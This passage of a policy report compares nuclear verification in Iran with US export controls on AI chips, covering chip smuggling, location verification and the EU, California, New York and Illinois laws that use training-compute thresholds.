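| Natural (0.7%) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 0% | About a year |
| 5% | 19 kg | 56 SWU | 71% | About 100 days |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90% | About 34 days |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% | About 8 days |

Most of the enrichment work comes early because natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, and the plant has to process all of it. Enriching 218 kg of natural uranium to get 19 kg at 5 per cent removes most of the uranium-238, and by 60 per cent little is left to remove. The times are minimums, since a real operator would also need to rearrange the centrifuges and would lose some material.

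The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, applied this kind of calculation to Iran's actual stock. It found that Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into its 60 per cent uranium and needed 564 more, about 1 per cent as much, to bring it to 90 per cent. The formula gives the same 564 if Iran leaves 20 per cent uranium-235 in the tails. Stopping there would save time but produce about 250 kg of weapon-grade uranium instead of about 290 kg.

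Some specialists think even these figures overstate the remaining step. Lyman (2025) points out in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment* that 60 per cent uranium can itself be used in a weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security agrees in *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters*, and thinks Iran could easily adapt its designs, which used 90 per cent uranium. The IAEA counts 41.7 kg of uranium at 60 per cent as a significant quantity. If Iran used the material directly, its breakout time would be zero. It would still have to turn uranium gas into metal parts, which the IAEA estimates would take one to three weeks, and build the weapon.

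### How Iran's breakout time shrank

A 2015 agreement between Iran and six other powers limited Iran's uranium stock as well as providing for its inspection. Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent, and had to reduce its declared enrichment capacity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the aim was to keep Iran's breakout time at one year or more for at least ten years. Unlike ordinary safeguards, which only provide information, these input controls gave other governments time to respond.

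The United States left the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. From May 2019 Iran abandoned the limits step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April. According to the Congressional Research Service, an American official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week in March 2022.

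Inspectors followed the growth of the stock closely. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew by 32.3 kg between 17 May and 13 June 2025. At that rate Iran was adding a significant quantity about every five weeks. Inspectors visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June, two days before Israel began bombing.

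Inspectors had already lost track of Iran's centrifuges, however. Iran had closed its centrifuge workshops to them in February 2021 and removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras in June 2022. The agency says it will never be able to reconstruct the record of how many centrifuges Iran made, so anyone looking for a secret plant did not know how many machines it might hold. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* adds that the highly enriched stock makes secret sites a greater risk, because a plant that starts from such material can be smaller and easier to hide.

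### The stock after the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June Iran had a total of 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material and estimated the other 8 kg from how the plants had been running. By the agency's measure, the 60 per cent stock would be enough for about ten bombs.

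Iran also had up to 6,024 kg of uranium enriched to up to 5 per cent, which receives less attention. If all of it was at 5 per cent, the formula gives about 316 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for about eleven more bombs, though Iran would need many more centrifuges to make it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found that the uranium below 60 per cent contained almost half of the separative work in Iran's stocks, so removing only the 60 per cent uranium would leave much of that work in place.

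The strikes badly damaged the three enrichment plants, which had contained over 20,000 centrifuges, and the area at Isfahan where Iran could produce uranium metal. On the day the attacks began, Iran's foreign minister wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and the IAEA replied that Iran had to declare any movement of the material. The agency later withdrew its inspectors for safety, and on 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it. The IAEA has received no accounting reports on the affected stock since the attacks.

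An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 was meant to bring the inspectors back, but Iran ended it in November after the IAEA's board demanded information about the stock. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its 20 and 60 per cent uranium. The IAEA asked to check the contents, but Iran did not let it in. Three weeks later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

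The IAEA's newest report on Iran, dated 13 November 2026 and published in condensed form by the Iranian news site Tabnak, records that presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on 17 June. The memorandum provided for a final agreement that would deal with Iran's enriched stock, for example by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its November report, the agency states that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, but it does not find that Iran has done so. Inspectors have been able to work only at the Bushehr power station, whose fuel is much less useful for a bomb than the missing uranium.

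Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 12 June 2025 that it intended to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Iran had stopped following the rule on early design information in 2021, so the agency had no earlier notice. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

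Satellites cannot replace inspections. In November the Institute for Science and International Security reported fast construction of a fortified tunnel complex at Bahjat-Abad, halfway between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought the complex might be for missiles but could not rule out a nuclear purpose (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Inspectors with the Additional Protocol's powers could have asked to take samples there.

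The loss of access makes it much harder to estimate how soon Iran could make a bomb. After the 2025 strikes, Iran Watch judged that once Iran had set up new sites and centrifuges, it could in theory enrich enough uranium in less than a month if most of the material and some machines were recoverable, but that it could take several years if little or nothing was. Before the strikes the estimate was about a week, but governments knew what Iran had and where most of it was. The bombing may well have gained more time than inspections could have, but nobody outside Iran can now measure how much time it gained.

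### Access and enforcement

Iran says it cannot admit inspectors while it is under threat. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had told the board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but he also insists that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

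Iran's fear is reasonable, because an accurate list of where it keeps its uranium would also identify targets for attack. But secrecy would also protect a bomb programme, and other governments cannot tell which motive Iran has. Russia and China joined Iran in calling for an end to hostilities and guarantees against new attacks before inspections resume. The Security Council has received a report of Iran's breach, but these two members, which both have vetoes, want to handle it on Iran's terms. The Council was in a similar position when it received the report on North Korea in 1993.

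The IAEA cannot on its own force a government to admit inspectors or give up material. Inspectors got full access in Iraq because the Security Council ordered it after a war. They could monitor North Korea's freeze and Iran's 2015 limits because each government got something in return. Both arrangements failed when one side decided the exchange was no longer worth it, in Iran's case while inspectors were reporting that Iran was meeting the limits.

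## US export controls on AI chips

The United States limits China's supply of AI chips through its own trade law. Unlike Iran, which promised not to build nuclear weapons, China has never promised to go without the chips, so a Chinese company that obtains them illegally breaks American law but no treaty. The controls depend on the fact that few companies make the chips and on the American government's power over those companies.

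### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips used to train AI but owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the chips for it. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips in 2023.

TSMC prints circuits onto silicon with light, and a shorter wavelength allows finer circuits. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the older method. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and three firms in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of this memory.

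Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods made with its technology. The rule covers a chip made in Taiwan because the factory uses American tools and software. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a chip remains subject to US export controls even after a foreign company builds it into a server.

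The United States also restricts exports of chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, tightened these rules and added controls on high-bandwidth memory. It also put 140 more organisations on its trade blacklist, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Controls on machines are harder to evade than controls on chips, because an extreme ultraviolet machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running, while a chip is small and works without its maker's help.

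Even so, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes fairly advanced chips with older machines by printing the same layer several times. This takes longer and produces more faulty chips.

### How a chip comes under control

BIS classes a chip mainly by its *total processing performance*, or TPP. TPP is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, for example, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

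Under the rules of October 2023, a data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its *performance density* (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by selling several small chips for the buyer to link together.

The first rules, of October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a processing performance score above 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly.

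| Nvidia chip | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 rules | October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 5,000 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 400 | 5,000 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 900 | 15,800 | 19 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 400 | 15,800 | 19 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 900 | 2,400 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

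BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap a year later by dropping the link-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just under the new limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for that chip too, and a few months later it began granting licences. A list of chemicals can also be designed around, as the agent used on Navalny showed, but chip designers can target a published limit much more precisely than chemists can.

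The thresholds also depend on officials knowing whose chip it is. CSIS describes allegations that Huawei, a Chinese company on the blacklist, bought TSMC-made chips through front companies. Since January 2025 BIS has presumed that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it has approved the designer or the factory can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the latest rules give factories fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the designer comes from a country of concern.

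### From the first rules to the diffusion rule

The October 2022 rules applied to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls them the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to the country. The October 2023 version extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to companies abroad headquartered in China, since a Chinese firm could otherwise have bought chips through a foreign branch.

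In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much wider rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could receive. It would also have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights, which anyone can already download. Most AI proposals avoid controls on trained models because files are so easy to copy.

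The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce the rule, so the rule's control on model weights was never tested. BIS did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the level that triggers the strictest controls, but its memory is larger and faster. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

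Under the rule published in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the units its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. The chips already passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff on them.

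The House Foreign Affairs Committee later released data showing that officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

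The Chinese government was the main obstacle by then. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and required its own import licences. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending the Chinese government's permission.

Sales had picked up by the autumn. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the decision was final, according to Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, a Ukrainian news report based on Reuters.

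### Rules for the rest of the world

Meanwhile, the administration was considering a replacement for the diffusion rule. In March 2026 Reuters saw a draft that tied the conditions for a sale to the size of the installation, as reported in The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*.

| Chips in the installation | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented linking them into a cluster |
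| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by American export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The visits would have added something close to inspection to the controls. But Saif Khan, an official in the Biden administration, objected that the worldwide licence requirement was too broad and might serve as a bargaining tool with allies.

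The rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026, in force since 19 November, addresses a gap in the earlier rules, which covered the shipment of chips but left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in foreign data centres. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) had identified remote access as easier than smuggling. Reuters reports that data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power to train and run models.

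Exporters now need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Running at full speed, they would take more than three years to perform the 8 × 10^25 FLOP of the training run described at the start of this report, so the limit is well below what a leading developer needs.

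The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. If the centre will not identify its customers, the exporter must assume that it needs a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or posts to users.

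BIS also began requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for smuggling. It now requires licences for about 45 countries. Sales to American companies operating in the five new countries are exempt if the exporter reports each sale.

The new data-centre rule depends on the user and the use as well as the chip, which brings it closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion. It is also harder to enforce than a rule on shipments. Ansari warns that a customer can spread its work over several cloud providers, none of which sees all of it.

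### How many chips leak

Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, and many never enter the United States. Smugglers exploit this by hiding the real buyer behind intermediaries in other countries. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China.

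*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, these chips have as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026, but they are probably spread across many sites, which makes them less useful for a single large training run.

She interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. He explained that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the total amount smuggled. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, and at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, then built statistical models of the total, including undetected smuggling.

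How much chip smuggling goes undetected is largely a matter of judgement. If investigators had found 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling went undetected, and a million if 90 per cent did. Epoch AI's published range is about as wide. According to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026), it runs from the equivalent of 290,000 H100s to 1.6 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI computing power.

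Trade statistics also suggest smuggling on a large scale. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 80,000 chips, less than a fifth of the 450,000. This is weak evidence on its own, because mismatches in trade figures can have innocent causes, as they do for chemicals, but it comes from a different source than the criminal cases.

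Direct counts are far smaller than the estimates. C4ADS, an American research group, traced only 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The group counted only chips that the records named explicitly. Reconciling such a count with the estimates would require knowing how many purchases went unrecorded.

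### Checking where chips are

BIS uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips and occasional checks on foreign buyers to look for smuggling. It has few staff for this and no reliable way of knowing where a chip goes after it leaves the exporter. *Location verification* would let it track chips reliably. CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assessed five kinds of method by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits by inspectors and a method based on signal delay met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory-tracking software and satellite positioning each failed at least one.

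The second method, called ping-based verification, relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer three milliseconds after sending its signal, the round trip was at most 600 km, so the chip is within 300 km. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer. The chip's holder can make it look further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look closer, because the answer cannot be sped up.

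*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a scheme of this type would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling, and inspectors' visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than location verification in any of them. The researchers still want visits as a supplement, because someone has to investigate when a chip seems to be in the wrong place.

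CSET thinks the method can give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that it has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, and they propose identifying chips by small differences in the hardware instead. Their method has so far worked only in small tests. A chip that its owner disconnects cannot respond, and officials would have to find out whether it was smuggled, broken or in storage.

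A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location verification therefore helps against smuggling but does little about remote access, which was usually legal until November.

Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, and offers it to customers as an option. It opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips and oblige exporters to report diversion. Congress may include the bill in the annual defence act that it expects to pass in December 2026.

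### What the controls have achieved

The controls have probably limited how many good chips China has. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is less than a quarter of the number his department later approved for export in six months. Tang and Tran conclude that H200 sales help Chinese developers make up for a shortage of computing power.

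The effect on China's own chip industry is less clear. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American companies out of the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry. Supporters of H200 sales hoped the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs, but Tang and Tran found that they did not seem to be slowing China's drive to replace those designs. James reported that by August 2026 Chinese chips were taking over the home market, though this may be due more to the Chinese government's limits on imports than to the quality or number of the chips.

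Chinese AI models are close behind the frontier. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Chinese companies now make most of the strongest open-weight models, so these figures are a fair guide to Chinese progress, although a Chinese company might have a better model that it has not released.

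Chinese developers could have much less computing power than American ones and still be only four months behind, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation a model needs. Barnett cites reductions of threefold to sixtyfold a year. Four months of progress would let a developer match the leader's model with about 70 per cent of the computation at the slowest rate, or about 25 per cent at the fastest. The shortage of chips would affect Chinese developers more when they serve millions of users or run many experiments at once, which model rankings do not measure.

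The export controls are not the only reason Chinese AI developers lag behind American ones. American developers also started earlier, have more money and see their own results first. Chinese developers can shorten the lag without more chips by reading published research or by training their models on the answers of American models (distillation). Nobody knows how large the lag would have been without the controls.

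Chinese developers may also have used the restricted chips. On 12 November 2026, Will Depue, an American researcher, published evidence that six models from four Chinese companies carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and which the United States does not allow in China. Before training, a program fills a model with pseudorandom numbers in a pattern that depends partly on the type of chip, and some of that pattern survives training. For one DeepSeek model, Depue exactly reproduced 445 rows of the original numbers on a Blackwell chip, but not on an older H100.

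His method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had already said which chips they used, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, a Bulgarian news report. But the traces do not show where the chips were. A company could have rented them legally abroad, or used them for the first step and other chips for most of the training. If the finding holds up, it still weakens any claim that the lag measures how well the controls work, since the developers of at least some of the models compared used chips that the controls were meant to deny them.

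### One country's rules

No treaty supports these controls. China does not declare its AI chips to anyone, and no international inspectors count them. American officials can check a buyer in another country only if that country cooperates. The Australia Group also relies on national export licences, but its 42 member countries agree on what to control. The chip rules are mostly American, though the Netherlands and a few other allies restrict chipmaking machines under their own laws.

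Acting alone has let the United States move faster than a treaty body could. It restricted the A800 and H800 within a year, while the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to first amend its lists. But one government can loosen its rules just as quickly. The United States moved the H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review within weeks of Trump's announcement, although the chip's capabilities had not changed.

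Companies with an interest in the sales can also influence the terms. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports testimony that Nvidia showed the proposed conditions for H200 sales to Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the intended buyers, and passed their comments to American officials. The Commerce Department says that consulting licence applicants is normal and that the final conditions protected national security.

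The controls also place no requirements on American developers, who may buy as many chips as they can afford. The Chinese government therefore gains nothing by helping to find smuggled chips, and has little reason to tell the United States how many it has.

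## Training-compute thresholds in law

The export controls do not restrict American developers, but other laws apply to them once they train a large enough model. A *training-compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law with such a threshold, and a US executive order had one from October 2023 to January 2025. These rules require developers to report on their models, test them or hire an auditor, but do not limit how much compute anyone may use.

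### What each law requires

The EU's AI Act has the lowest main threshold. Under its *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Act then treats it as a model "with systemic risk". The provider must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

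A provider can contest the presumption, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission can also add a model that used less compute, based on criteria such as the number of weights, the quality or size of the data set and the kinds of input and output (reproduced at ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu). The Act therefore backs its compute threshold with a broader rule, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention backs its schedules with the general purpose criterion.

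President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers had to tell the federal government about their plans for such training runs, and cloud companies had to check who their foreign customers were (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, for which Ansari gives the threshold as 10^20 operations a second, with fast links between the machines. About 100,000 H100 chips could reach that speed, and running at full speed they would perform 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

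The California Legislature then adopted the federal number in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. When a frontier developer releases such a model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

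New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require an independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because leading developers operate in all of them.

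| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | In effect | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Since August 2025 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| US executive order | 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | October 2023 to January 2025 | Report training plans and safety test results |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Since January 2026 | Publish a report on each model, report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a risk plan |
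| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | From January 2027 | As in California, with faster incident reports; large developers also register |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | From January 2027, risk plan and audit from 2028 | As in New York, and large developers also hire an independent auditor every year |

New York and Illinois come closest to a ban by prohibiting large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the state can ask for more information. In New York, a company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees it owes. This is a registration rule because it gives the state no power to refuse a properly completed statement.

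The state laws could stop a release only indirectly, by requiring large developers to comply with their own published risk plans. If a company's plan rules out releasing a certain kind of model without certain safeguards, releasing it without them breaks the law. But the company writes the plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the EU, the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model because of the risk it poses, but not merely because its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP.

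These thresholds resemble Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a factory to declare output above a set amount but does not limit how much it makes. Under Schedule 3, the OPCW also chooses and sends inspectors. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

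### How developers count their compute

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give two methods for estimating training compute, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. With the hardware method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed they reach in practice. For example, 20,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

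With the architecture method, the developer counts the arithmetic that the model itself needs. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, a typical model needs about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore roughly

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

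Training a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens also takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Comparing the results of both methods can reveal an honest mistake, but both depend on the developer's own figures.

A model whose first training run used 6 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the EU threshold but not the American ones. However, California, New York and Illinois also count later fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer rewards good results. If the developer used another 5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the state laws would apply. The EU also counts computation that the developer uses to generate artificial training data.

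EU providers must report a model's training compute. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, they have two weeks to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, and they must explain how they made the estimate. The American states require less. California requires model reports to include the model's languages and release date but not its training compute. Each developer determines for itself whether it meets the threshold, and the state learns the result when the developer publishes a report or files a statement.

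No government independently checks these figures. According to Ansari, none can confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant training run, or rule out that they have split a run among several companies' computers to stay under the threshold. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari thinks regulators could feasibly use these records now. But the records do not cover what a developer does in its own data centre.

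Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a large developer has met its duties on risk plans and reports, but does not have to measure compute. A developer that wrongly classed itself as below the threshold of 10^26 operations would not have to hire an auditor.

Large companies would still take a risk by lying. Many employees know how big a training run was, and California protects staff responsible for safety if they report that their employer has broken the act. The Commission can demand documents from providers and fine them. These risks might deter a listed company from lying, but they would do little to reassure a rival government.

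Bernabei and colleagues warn that stronger checks would raise objections about privacy and trade secrets. They suggest that software on the chips should collect only limited information, such as whether a run has passed a threshold, and not the training data.

### Why legislators use compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, whereas testers can measure its capabilities only afterwards, when someone may already have copied the weights. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that large-scale training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". California's definition likewise covers a company that has started training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

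A high threshold also spares most companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the EU's threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has become less selective since the Act passed. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that it believed were above it.

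In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest case for such thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny, because it is related to capability and regulators can measure it early. They did not think compute alone should determine what precautions a developer must take. Current laws mostly follow this advice, since crossing the threshold leads to tests and plans that address the model's actual risks.

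A threshold used as a filter can tolerate some mistakes if they do little harm. A developer whose harmless model crosses 10^26 operations has to write some reports, which is a small burden for a company that can afford such a run. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so it presumably found the duties acceptable. If training above the threshold were illegal, the developer of a harmless model would lose it. Missing a dangerous model is already a serious mistake, because a model below the threshold escapes every duty that depends on it.

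### What the count leaves out

Sara Hooker, who then led an AI research lab at Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but disagree with her about whether regulators have anything better to use before training starts.

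A compute threshold does not reflect what a model learns from. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ greatly in danger if one learned from novels and the other from detailed records of virus experiments. The 2023 order partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data. The state laws omit this lower threshold and cover only models trained on a broad data set and designed for general use, so they exclude a specialised model for designing proteins or viruses, however much compute it uses.

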